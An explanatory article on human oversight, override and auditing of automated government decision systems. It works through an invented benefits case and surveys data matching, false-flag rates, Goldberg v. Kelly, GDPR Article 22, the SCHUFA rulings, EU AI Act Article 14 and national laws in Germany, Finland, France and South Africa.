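# Human override and auditability of automated government decision systems

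## How an automated public decision is made and where a person can stop it

Governments use software to decide who receives a benefit, who owes a fine, who may board a flight and whose identity papers remain valid. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision or produces a result that an official acts on. Some of these systems apply written rules, some compare databases, and some calculate a score with a model trained on past cases. A human override occurs when an authorised person stops, changes or sets aside the system's output, in a single case or for the whole system. A system is auditable if someone who did not run it can establish what it did and whether that was lawful and accurate.

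The law often defines automation more narrowly. In *When is a decision automated?*, a study of migration, asylum and mobility, Palmiotto (2024) argued that current legal definitions fail to cover systems that assist officials without replacing them. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, proposes as a presumption that where officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated alone.

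The same paper defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Oversight is "meaningful" if that involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality. It is "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. An official with an override button but only ten seconds per file can intervene, but is unlikely to improve the decisions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes intervention as overriding, suspending or disregarding an output. It also extends oversight to measures taken after a system has acted, whereas the 2025 paper focuses on the moment before an output takes effect.

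### One case, from data to appeal

Dana Marsh, an invented claimant, earns £900 a month in a café and receives £400 a month towards her rent. The benefit stops when monthly earnings pass £1,200. Every employer sends its payroll file to the government, and the benefits agency gets a copy. A warehouse in another city employs a different Dana Marsh, born on the same day, and has left her national insurance number out of its file. The agency's data staff could notice the missing number at this stage and send the file back at almost no cost, because nobody has yet lost any money. The claimant can see and correct the earnings she reported herself, but she cannot see the warehouse's file and has no reason to suspect that it will affect her.

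Software then matches the records. Where the number is missing, it uses name and date of birth, so it attaches £1,100 of warehouse wages to the café worker. Somebody in the agency chose that criterion. A stricter one would merge fewer strangers' records but miss some real second jobs. An analyst could check a few hundred matches by hand and tighten the criterion for everyone. In the US, the Social Security Administration's inspector general found that parts of the agency applied matching criteria inconsistently across its verification systems (Social Security OIG, 2026).

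The software then applies the rule by adding £900 and £1,100 and comparing the total with the £1,200 limit. A policy official can read the rule and have a programmer change it, but Marsh's caseworker can do neither. After two successive months over the limit, the software flags the case, which marks it as one that may break a rule and needs action or inquiry. The agency set this two-month threshold, and whoever sets it decides how many people the agency will pursue. A six-month threshold would have delayed the flag on Marsh's case, but it would also have let real overpayments continue for longer.

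When the second month's file arrives, the software flags Marsh and instructs the payment system to withhold her £400. An official who checked the flag before that instruction took effect could still prevent the harm, which is why the EDPS considers this interval the most important for oversight. Nobody checks Marsh's flag, and a letter reaches her six days after the missed payment. If the letter lists the two employers, she can identify the mistake in a minute, because only she knows that she has never worked in a warehouse. She has to phone and guess what went wrong if it mentions only a change in her income.

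Marsh asks for a review. The reviewer, an official who checks a system's output before or after it takes effect, can restore her payment. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, gives four conditions for a reviewer to be useful. In Marsh's case, these are a working release button, a screen that shows where each wage figure came from, managers who tolerate overrides, and a reviewer who wants to get the case right more than to clear the queue. *Human review*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, adds a manageable caseload and a process for re-reviewing decisions in case a reviewer makes a mistake. Even then, the reviewer may confirm the flag because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

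Marsh can then appeal to a tribunal, which can replace the agency's decision. The tribunal sees only the evidence that she and the agency bring, and it can order the agency to restore her benefit and pay the arrears. But the matching criterion stays the same, so next month's payroll file may produce the same flag.

### Rules, matches and trained models

The rule in Marsh's case was correct and the software applied it correctly, but the error came from the match. Matching errors are distinct from faults in fixed rules and from faults in models that learn from data.

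A fixed rule is a policy that people wrote down and programmers translated into code. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, argues in favour of such rules that software applies them the same way every time, so two people in the same position receive the same decision, which a group of caseworkers cannot guarantee. But programmers may mistranslate the policy. Where the policy is vague, they may decide what it means themselves, and in effect make policy without authority. People can also submit only the facts that the software has a field for. The chapter cites a system for allocating home care in which an assessor recorded that a claimant had no foot problems because the claimant was an amputee. The chapter stresses that none of these failures originates in machine learning.

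Data matching compares records about a person held in different databases to find inconsistencies. It can join the wrong people's records, as happened to Marsh. It can also mislead when it joins the right ones, because the second agency may misinterpret a record made for another purpose. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, matched airline data with its Child Benefit records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC knew that the airline data recorded an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. It still opened 23,794 enquiries in its first rollout, in 2025, and suspended payment at the start of each. Australia's Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019 also used data matching. According to the EDPS, it compared tax-office income data with the income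 that claimants had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate human oversight.

A trained model derives its decision rule from examples. Some models learn to imitate officials' past decisions and reproduce any flaws in them. Others learn to predict an outcome, such as whether an investigator will find an overpayment, which their designers must choose as a stand-in for what the agency wants to know. The model produces a score, and the weights used to calculate it may be hard for anyone to explain.

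This opacity is a real disadvantage, but a plain match can harm claimants just as much, because the harm depends on what the agency does with the output, such as suspending payments, and to how many people. Reviewers may even find a match harder to doubt, because "second employer: warehouse" looks like a fact, whereas a fraud score of 72 out of 100 gives them some reminder that the figure is an estimate. Trained models are also not yet the norm everywhere. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one machine-learning model in use at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), with four more in development and testing. Safeguards written only for "AI" would not cover Marsh's case.

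### Override, pause, appeal and audit

People who call for "human control" of such systems may have any of four powers in mind.

| Power | Who holds it | What it changes | What it leaves as it was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overriding one case | A reviewer | The output for one person | The rule, the match and everyone else's case |
| Pausing the system | An official with authority to stop it | New outputs for everybody | Payments already stopped |
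| Deciding an appeal | A tribunal or other body that can replace the decision | The decision under challenge | The cases of people who did not appeal |
| Auditing | Someone who did not run the system | What others know about the system | Every decision, until somebody acts on the findings |

An agency can have one of these powers without the others. Marsh's reviewer could restore her £400 yet be unable to stop the software from merging other people's wages the same night. The EDPS checklist therefore lists the powers separately. An operator's job description should state that she may override decisions, and a formal mechanism should let her halt the entire system ("stop-the-line" authority) without fear of reprisal. Affected people should have a way to appeal, and an independent third party should audit both the system and its operators.

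Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly divide oversight by time and level. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before harm occurs. Systemic oversight uses aggregate data over days or weeks and leads to redesign or retraining. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At every level, they argue, a person needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. An appeal does not fit neatly into any of the three types, because the person affected starts it and need not wait for an official to notice a fault.

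Claims keep arriving while the software is paused, so the agency needs a tested manual or simpler procedure to fall back on, and the ICO suggests arranging one in advance. A pause also doesn't help people the system has already harmed. The National Audit Office records that when HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025, its staff still had to work through thousands of existing ones.

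### How many flagged people have done nothing wrong

Suppose the agency checks 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 5,000 are ineligible. Its system flags 90% of the ineligible claimants and 1% of the eligible ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ineligible | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Eligible | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

The false-flag share is the share of flagged people who did nothing wrong. Here it is 9,950 ÷ 14,450, or about 69%. An agency could truthfully announce that its system wrongly flags just 1% of eligible claimants, even though more than two in three of the people whose payments it stopped were entitled to them. The two figures differ because eligible people outnumber ineligible ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many errors.

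The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people who are ineligible. If 100,000 of the million were ineligible, the same software would flag 90,000 of them and 9,000 eligible people, and the false-flag share would fall to about 9%. At the original base rate, the software could flag no more than about one eligible person in 2,000 to bring that share down to 10%. An accuracy figure from one benefit is therefore a poor guide to another. The National Audit Office reports an estimated overpayment rate of 9.7% for Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, in 2024-25. HMRC's estimate of fraud and error in Child Benefit for the same year was 2.0%. Both are shares of spending, not of claimants, but the gap is wide.

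Real programmes have come close to the invented figure. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, presents data obtained from DWP on an algorithm that selects Housing Benefit claims for review. After three years of use, one in three of the claimants sent for review was receiving the wrong amount, compared with two in three in the pilot. The National Audit Office estimated that HMRC confirmed 38% of the travel-data matches it investigated in the first rollout as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. Another 59% of the rollout cases proved eligible or dropped out after a check of employment records. The auditors warn that changes in procedure make the two stages hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone. Still, both programmes had a higher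 share of correct flags in the pilot than in full operation.

### Acting first and asking first

When a system flags a claim, the agency can stop the payment and then invite the claimant to prove her entitlement, or it can keep paying while it inquires. The software, data and flags can be identical either way, but the choice determines who bears the cost of a wrong flag during the inquiry.

Suppose the benefit is £400 a month and inquiries take one month. With the figures above, acting first withholds £3.98 million from 9,950 eligible people, while asking first pays £1.8 million to 4,500 ineligible people. The agency can later repay the eligible and try to recover money from the ineligible, so neither sum is a final loss. But a household that misses its rent is less able to wait than a treasury. The case for acting first is stronger when a smaller share of flags is false and when money is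 hard to recover once paid.

In the first rollout of its Child Benefit fraud checks, HMRC suspended payments immediately and wrote to claimants for evidence of residence. The National Audit Office reports that from March 2026 HMRC gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before suspending payments. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* adds that claimants would have a further month to respond before HMRC considered ending payments. Under the revised process, travel data and an employment check are no longer enough by themselves to suspend a claim at the outset.

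### Three positions on control

Some people think an official should decide every serious case before the decision takes effect, using the software as an aid. Others would let the software decide, arguing that it is faster and more consistent, and focus on finding and correcting errors afterwards. A third group doubts that either human review or later correction is enough, and wants legislatures, courts, auditors and regulators to control what an agency may automate and under what conditions. These groups disagree about four factual questions: whether reviewers catch the system's errors, who gains power when software replaces officials, whether an outsider can establish what the system did, and whether an agency can reverse its wrong decisions before the harm becomes permanent.

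## The case for a human decision in every serious case

People who want an official to decide every serious case would still let software find the cases, collect the evidence and suggest an answer. In the invented example above, officials would decide only the 14,450 flagged cases, rather than read every file, and would do so before any payment stops. Reuben Steiger, an entrepreneur, gave the popular version of this view in *The Algorithm Said No*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Contrarian. He argued that a machine can recommend but should never decide, and that there must be a person who can explain every refusal and answer for it.

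### Facts the rules did not foresee

Whoever writes a rule has to guess which facts will matter. Altagracia Guzman, one of 20 named plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), received family assistance in New York City. She feared losing it because she had not helped the city sue her estranged husband, and she argued that the policy requiring such help did not fit the facts of her case. Software could have established whether she had cooperated, but it could have judged whether the policy fitted her case only if someone had anticipated circumstances like hers and written a rule for them. An official can decide a case even when no one anticipated its circumstances.

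In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that agencies should not automate decisions that call for standards rather than rules. A rule fixes the outcome for a given set of facts, whereas a standard leaves the decision-maker to weigh considerations that may conflict. Signs of such a decision include a law providing that an official "may" act and a policy that lets people plead extenuating circumstances. Citron also warned that agencies might drop good policies because they are hard to code. A legal-services worker in Massachusetts told her that IT specialists had talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been expensive to automate.

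An official who can make exceptions can also act on prejudice. Citron accepted this objection and preferred well-built automation where consistency matters more than discretion. For other decisions, she suggested that the software list the factors to consider and require officials to enter their reasons.

Her argument therefore covers only cases that require judgment, and not all serious cases do. Comparing Dana Marsh's supposed earnings with the limit requires none. Advocates of a human decision reply that the error in Marsh's case was in the data match, and that someone still had to ask whether the data described the right person.

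### Reasons, and a person who answers for them

In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court required the person deciding a welfare case to be impartial, to have taken no part in the decision under review, and to state reasons and identify the evidence behind them. A claimant can question a named official about those reasons, and managers can discipline the official for carelessness. Neither is possible with a program, even if it prints a reason code. When no official decides, the people involved can easily shift responsibility. The programmer can say they followed the policy, the policy team can say it relied on the vendor, and the caseworker can say they only read out what was on the screen.

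This argument rests on legitimacy and does not depend on officials being more accurate than software. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among the people subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. People who cannot tell why a system acted may find even a correct decision arbitrary. Abiri cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when the authorities explain them clearly.

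It is less clear that a person must make the first decision. Where nobody can explain individual outputs, Abiri would accept published principles, short letters giving reasons and a predictable way to get a review. An agency could offer all of that even if software made the first decision. The argument from legitimacy therefore requires a human decision beforehand only if one adds that an official who only hears complaints never took responsibility for withholding the money. This addition has some merit, but it assumes that the official who decides first has a real choice. If she signs hundreds of refusals a day, she takes the blame for decisions she could not examine.

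### A hearing before the payment stops

The timing argument is the strongest of the three, and *Goldberg* is its main source. New York's procedure already had people at every step. A caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree before the city proposed to stop the aid. The recipient then had seven days to request a review of the file by a higher official and submit a written statement. After the payments stopped, she could get a full hearing before an independent state officer and, if she won, recover everything wrongly withheld.

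The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because recipients could not appear in person before the official who made the final decision, give evidence orally or question adverse witnesses. Many could not write an effective statement, and the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them could not be relied on to present their side. A procedure could therefore be unconstitutional even if three officials looked at the case. *Goldberg* supports requiring that the person affected be heard early enough for it to matter, as well as having a human in the process.

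Back pay did not solve the problem, because stopping aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible recipient "of the very means by which to live while he waits", and having to search for food and rent money would leave him less able to fight the decision. The Court contrasted welfare recipients with blacklisted contractors and taxpayers refused an exemption, who could usually survive the delay. It also acknowledged that officials may seize unfit food first and hold a hearing later. On this reasoning, a case can be called serious if a later correction cannot undo what the person suffers while waiting.

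Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed ineligible, many of them too poor ever to repay. The majority accepted that this money was probably lost, but thought that prompt hearings and better use of staff would limit the cost. In the invented example, if all 14,450 flagged claimants asked for a two-hour hearing, the agency would need 28,900 hours, or about 18 officials working 1,600 hours a year. Each month of waiting would also cost the £1.8 million in payments to ineligible claimants mentioned earlier. An agency with a million claimants could probably afford that if it kept the wait short, but New York had not done so. State rules promised a full hearing within 10 working days and a decision within another 12, and the Court recorded a concession that officials did not meet those limits.

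The Court did not extend *Goldberg* to every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, and it told courts to weigh the person's interest, the errors that an additional procedure would prevent, and the government's interest, including cost. Citron argued that this test is poorly suited to software. Suppose an expert charges £20,000 to trace the fault in Marsh's case, and the same fault caused one in a hundred of the 9,950 wrong flags. Eligible people would be losing about £40,000 a month, and once a programmer had corrected the fault, every later case would benefit at almost no extra cost. A court that looks only at Marsh's claim would weigh the expert's full fee against her £400.

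### Article 22 and the two credit-score cases

European law addresses the same concern through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on a person or affects her in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

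The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Legal authorisation matters most to governments, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as examples. Article 22 lists minimum safeguards only for the contract and consent exceptions, namely the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In *SCHUFA* the court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must also provide these safeguards.

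A parliament can therefore let software stop a benefit, provided that the claimant can then have a person review the decision. Article 22 does not require that review to happen before the money stops, so it protects claimants less than *Goldberg* does on timing. The EU court has gone further for airline passenger records, requiring an official to check each match before the authorities act on it.

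*SCHUFA* began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked what data the agency held, it told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was a decision under Article 22 where a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the woman an explanation, and the bank generally could not give one. By the same reasoning, a fraud unit that sends scores to a benefits office could be making decisions if the office stops nearly every claim with a high score.

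The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, so that she could contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every processing step would be enough. A company that claims the information contains a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). By this standard, a useful letter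 to someone in Marsh's position would list the two employers and tell her that she would have kept her £400 without the warehouse's wages.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act adds design duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The table applies each part of the article to an invented model that scores benefit claims for fraud.

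| Part of Article 14 | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph 1 | The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively during use | The reviewer's screen shows the records behind each score |
| Paragraph 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | The provider plans for offices that might stop payments on the score alone |
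| Paragraph 3 | Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context; the provider builds them in, specifies them for the user organisation, or does both | The software holds a stop instruction until an official releases it |
| Paragraph 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | The reviewer knows that the model does badly with irregular wages |
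| Paragraph 4(b) | They must be able to remain aware of automation bias | Training includes convincing scores that are wrong |
| Paragraph 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly | The reviewer knows that a score of 72 does not mean a 72% chance of fraud |
| Paragraph 4(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | The reviewer can restore the payment |
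| Paragraph 4(e) | They must be able to intervene or bring the system to a safe halt | An official can stop new flags |
| Paragraph 5 | For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum | Does not apply to this model |

Most of Article 14 concerns what an overseer must be able to do. Only paragraph 5 requires human confirmation before anyone acts on a match, and it allows exemptions in some of the fields where a wrong match does the most harm. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains. The paper points out that the same organisation also decides how much time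 reviewers have and how managers measure their productivity, and either choice can undermine oversight even when the interface is well designed.

These duties were postponed and now apply from 2 December 2027 to the first group of high-risk systems, which includes those for benefit eligibility. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Article 14 would therefore do little for an EU claimant harmed by a simple data match, whereas Article 22 covers automated processing of personal data by any method.

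### The United States and Britain

Congress has passed no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It replaced M-24-10, which Abiri describes as requiring notice, human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. The newer memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. They must also offer affected people timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to implement these practices, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

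"Principal basis" is better wording than "solely" because it still applies when an official signs a decision based mainly on a system's output. But M-25-21 allows human review to come after the decision, and it binds only federal agencies. States run the eligibility systems for Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes) and food stamps, so people claiming those benefits must still rely on the Constitution and each programme's rules.

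The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22 in February 2026. It replaced the general prohibition on significant automated decisions with a narrower one, which has exceptions and covers only decisions that use specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Organisations can automate other significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data. They must inform the affected person, let her make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if she asks, so it is up to her to bring in a human.

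The Act defines a decision as "solely" automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, the organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which could settle doubtful cases or allow weak human review to qualify.

### When an approval counts as a decision

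The word "solely" gives agencies an incentive to add a person who does very little. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a barristers' chambers, describes the qualification as a long-standing concern. Suppose an official had to confirm each flag before the payment stopped, and got through 400 in a seven-hour day, or one every 63 seconds. If her click meant the decision was no longer solely automated, the claimant could lose the protection of the prohibition, the right to human intervention and the explanation that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* guarantees, and so have fewer rights than if no one had reviewed the decision.

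*SCHUFA* closes part of this gap. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling as applying even if bank staff took part, because they followed the scores in almost all cases. However, the court set no percentage, and it stressed that the case involved three parties, with a lender that could not explain a score made elsewhere. An agency that calculates and applies its own score has the information to explain it, so its lawyers could argue that *SCHUFA* does not cover it. A claimant would answer that the court also wanted to prevent organisations from evading Article 22, and that an agency can do so just as easily by dividing the work internally as two companies can by dividing it between them. The claimant has the better argument, but the judgment does not settle the point.

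DLA Piper reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, requires meaningful involvement by a person with the authority and competence to change the outcome. An agency can document both in a job description. Showing that the official uses that authority is harder, especially if she must justify disagreeing with the system in writing but can agree with one click.

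An override rate alone is weak evidence of real review because, as DLA Piper observes, very few overrides may indicate either an excellent system or excessive trust in it. Suppose reviewers override 2% of the 14,450 flags in the example, or 289. Since 9,950 of the flagged people are eligible, the reviewers have missed at least 9,661 wrong flags. If only 2% of the flags had been wrong, the same override rate could mean that the reviewers caught every error. A court needs an independent estimate of how many flags were wrong to tell a real reviewer from a nominal one.

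Citron's own work provides some of the best evidence against relying on a final human approval. In Colorado, between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, as their counterparts did in California and Texas, where similar systems also failed. Citron concluded that there was little meaningful difference between these mixed systems and fully automated ones, and blamed automation bias. She proposed training hearing officers about the bias and making them explain in detail why they relied on a computer's findings. Later experiments test whether reviewers can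 do this job at all. Ben Green, a researcher who studies government algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make faulty systems seem legitimate.

Some workers in Colorado knew the system was wrong, so automation bias does not explain everything that happened there. Officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds, and eligibility workers entered fictitious data to get past the errors. These workers had the judgment that advocates of human decisions value, but no proper way to override the output or correct the rule. Entering fictitious data could help an individual claimant, but it created a false record, and the cancer rule stayed in the software for about two years.

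## The case for full automation with correction afterwards

Supporters of full automation draw a different lesson from Colorado's cancer rule. It was wrong for every patient in the same way, so a programmer could correct it for all of them at once, whereas no single change can fix a hundred caseworkers who are tired, inconsistent or prejudiced. They think the system should decide immediately and tell the person the result, and officials should spend their time on the decisions that people challenge.

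Full automation with correction afterwards is closer to official policy than it sounds. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that endorse human review of important automated decisions. Supporters of full automation also accept human review, as long as it can come after the decision.

### How officials perform

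Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that government already runs on the algorithms of the human brain and office procedure. Officials forget things, get tired and favour evidence that confirms what they already believe, and in groups they suppress dissent. An agency should therefore compare a proposed system with the people it would replace, not with a perfect decision-maker.

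Some of the most striking evidence for full automation comes from disability claims. Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* cites a 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one Dallas office of the U.S. Social Security Administration. One judge granted fewer than 10% of claims and another more than 90%. Unless their caseloads differed enormously, a claimant's chances depended heavily on which judge she got. The agency sharply disputed aspects of the study. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) cites similar research on asylum, which found that factors relevant to the case explained only about a third of the outcomes.

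Other studies estimate how much better software could do. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) reports that a model for bail decisions could cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime, and that a model for choosing which factories to inspect for water pollution could increase the number of violators found by as much as 600%. Both figures are projections from past data. The bail figure is particularly hard to estimate because researchers can observe whether a defendant would offend on release only if a judge released him. Huq calls the bail result ambiguous because the benefit also depends on how the rest of the criminal justice system would use a more precise tool.

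Both estimates also concern trained models that predict behaviour, so they are little evidence about software that compares Dana Marsh's earnings with a limit. For simple rules, the argument for full automation rests on consistency and speed. Coglianese and Lai's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) mentions a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns at the U.S. Internal Revenue Service, which planned to hire up to 10,000 people to work through it. A slow system also harms people, such as someone who waits a year for a correct refund.

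Consistency is only valuable if the rule is right, because a wrong rule harms everyone it covers until somebody notices, while a harsh judge in Dallas harms only the claimants who come before her. Coglianese and Lai accept that automated systems bring errors of their own, and would automate a task only if the agency can define its goal precisely, has relevant and up-to-date data, and can show that the system improves on current practice. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the comparison itself because it leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Like Citron's argument, that objection applies mainly where the law calls for judgment.

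### Huq's alternative to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks what could justify a right to a human decision. People design, train and deploy every current system, so a right to "some human involvement" would add nothing. He argues that the right must therefore require a person to exercise judgment after the machine has classified the individual. He considers four possible grounds for it: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none supports a general right.

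Huq argues that American courts require a procedure that keeps errors across all cases to an acceptable level, but do not promise anyone a correct result. For tasks that a person or a model could do, the available evidence suggests that the model will often make fewer errors in total. In those cases, a right to a human decision would increase the number of people the state treats wrongly. His example is Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up an effective model for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to look, and it found far fewer bad pipes.

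Huq limits the argument to decisions that agencies make in large numbers and for which they have enough historical data. He includes welfare eligibility and bail but excludes decisions with an ethical component. Within those limits, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the agency could not rely on flawed training data, and the system would have to meet common industry standards of performance. He admits that lawyers still have to work out what due process, privacy and equality would require of it.

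Marsh could use such a right to challenge the matching criterion, which she could not do through her appeal. A court could order the agency to stop merging records on name and date of birth, which would protect everyone else with a common name. But Marsh would need evidence about other people's cases to win, and she has only her own letter.

### What German, Finnish and French law require

Several European countries allow full automation by statute, under conditions that differ in what they are meant to prevent. (Article 22 of the GDPR permits this if national law provides safeguards.)

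Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely automatically if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor latitude in assessing whether the legal conditions are met. An authority could therefore automate "the fee is €50 for vehicles over two tonnes" but not "the authority may waive the fee in cases of hardship". Section 24 requires an authority that automates decisions to consider relevant facts that the person submits and that the automatic procedure would miss.

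Germany has separate rules for tax and social benefits. A taxpayer can use a free-text field on the return to send the case to an official, and tax offices must select a random sample of returns for officials to examine fully. Under the tenth book of the Social Code, a benefits agency may automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Marsh's German counterpart would fall under that provision, which is looser than section 35a because it does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions.

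Finland changed its law in 2023, after a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration for automating decisions without an adequate legal basis. An authority may now automate a case if it has determined in advance that no part of the case requires individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow rules that people wrote beforehand from the applicable law, which excludes models that derive their own rules from past cases. The affected person must be able to request a correction free of charge, and a human must decide that request. The authority doesn't have to offer this remedy when it grants what the person asked for, so the remedy mainly protects people whose requests are refused.

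In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm. It noted that the authority must disclose the use of the algorithm, explain its main features on request and avoid sensitive data such as health records. If the person affected asks for the decision to be reconsidered, the authority cannot rely on the algorithm alone again. The Council added that the authority must understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain in detail how it treated that person. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

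French law limits unsupervised change in a system, whereas Finnish law limits where its rules come from. A fraud model trained once and then frozen might be lawful in France, if officials could explain its results, but could not decide cases alone in Finland. The most impressive estimates that Coglianese and Lai cite therefore come from the kind of system these statutes restrict. They come from trained models, while Finnish law admits only rules written by people, and German law excludes most decisions in which a model's estimate would replace an official's judgment.

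### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa automated a benefit for millions of very poor people, and its courts are now deciding whether it did so lawfully. The government created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. The grant now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Software checks each applicant's bank account and government databases on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. In April 2022, new regulations restricted applications to an online form and lowered the income threshold to R350 a month. They also made the bank check decisive when it conflicted with the databases.

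The bank check counts money coming in regardless of its purpose. Two lawyers who worked on the case give an example in Daily Maverick: an unemployed woman collects relatives' contributions to her aunt's funeral, and the system refuses her the grant because her account received the money. Applying the threshold requires someone to decide whether a deposit was income, a loan or money held for somebody else.

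Critics often cite the fall in the number of recipients. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, reports that 16 million people benefited at the start and 5.6 million by 2022. The High Court's figures differ. The judge, Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, recorded these totals for the months before and after the new regulations:

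| | March 2022 | April 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 15.8 million | 8.1 million |
| Approvals | 10.9 million | 5.6 million |
| Approvals as a share of applications | 69% | 69% |

The figure of 16 million is therefore probably a count of applications. Approvals fell by nearly half, almost entirely because fewer people applied, since the system approved the same share of applicants in both months. Twala treated it as undisputed that stricter eligibility criteria caused the drop. The lower threshold may have discouraged people from applying, and the online form shut out those without a phone or data. The grant also moved to a new legal basis that April and people had to reapply, so an early count may have missed some of them. The bank checks are unlikely to explain most of the fall, because the government had used them since 2020. The government later raised the threshold to R624,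 and by August 2026 about 8.5 million people were receiving the grant with monthly bank checks still in place.

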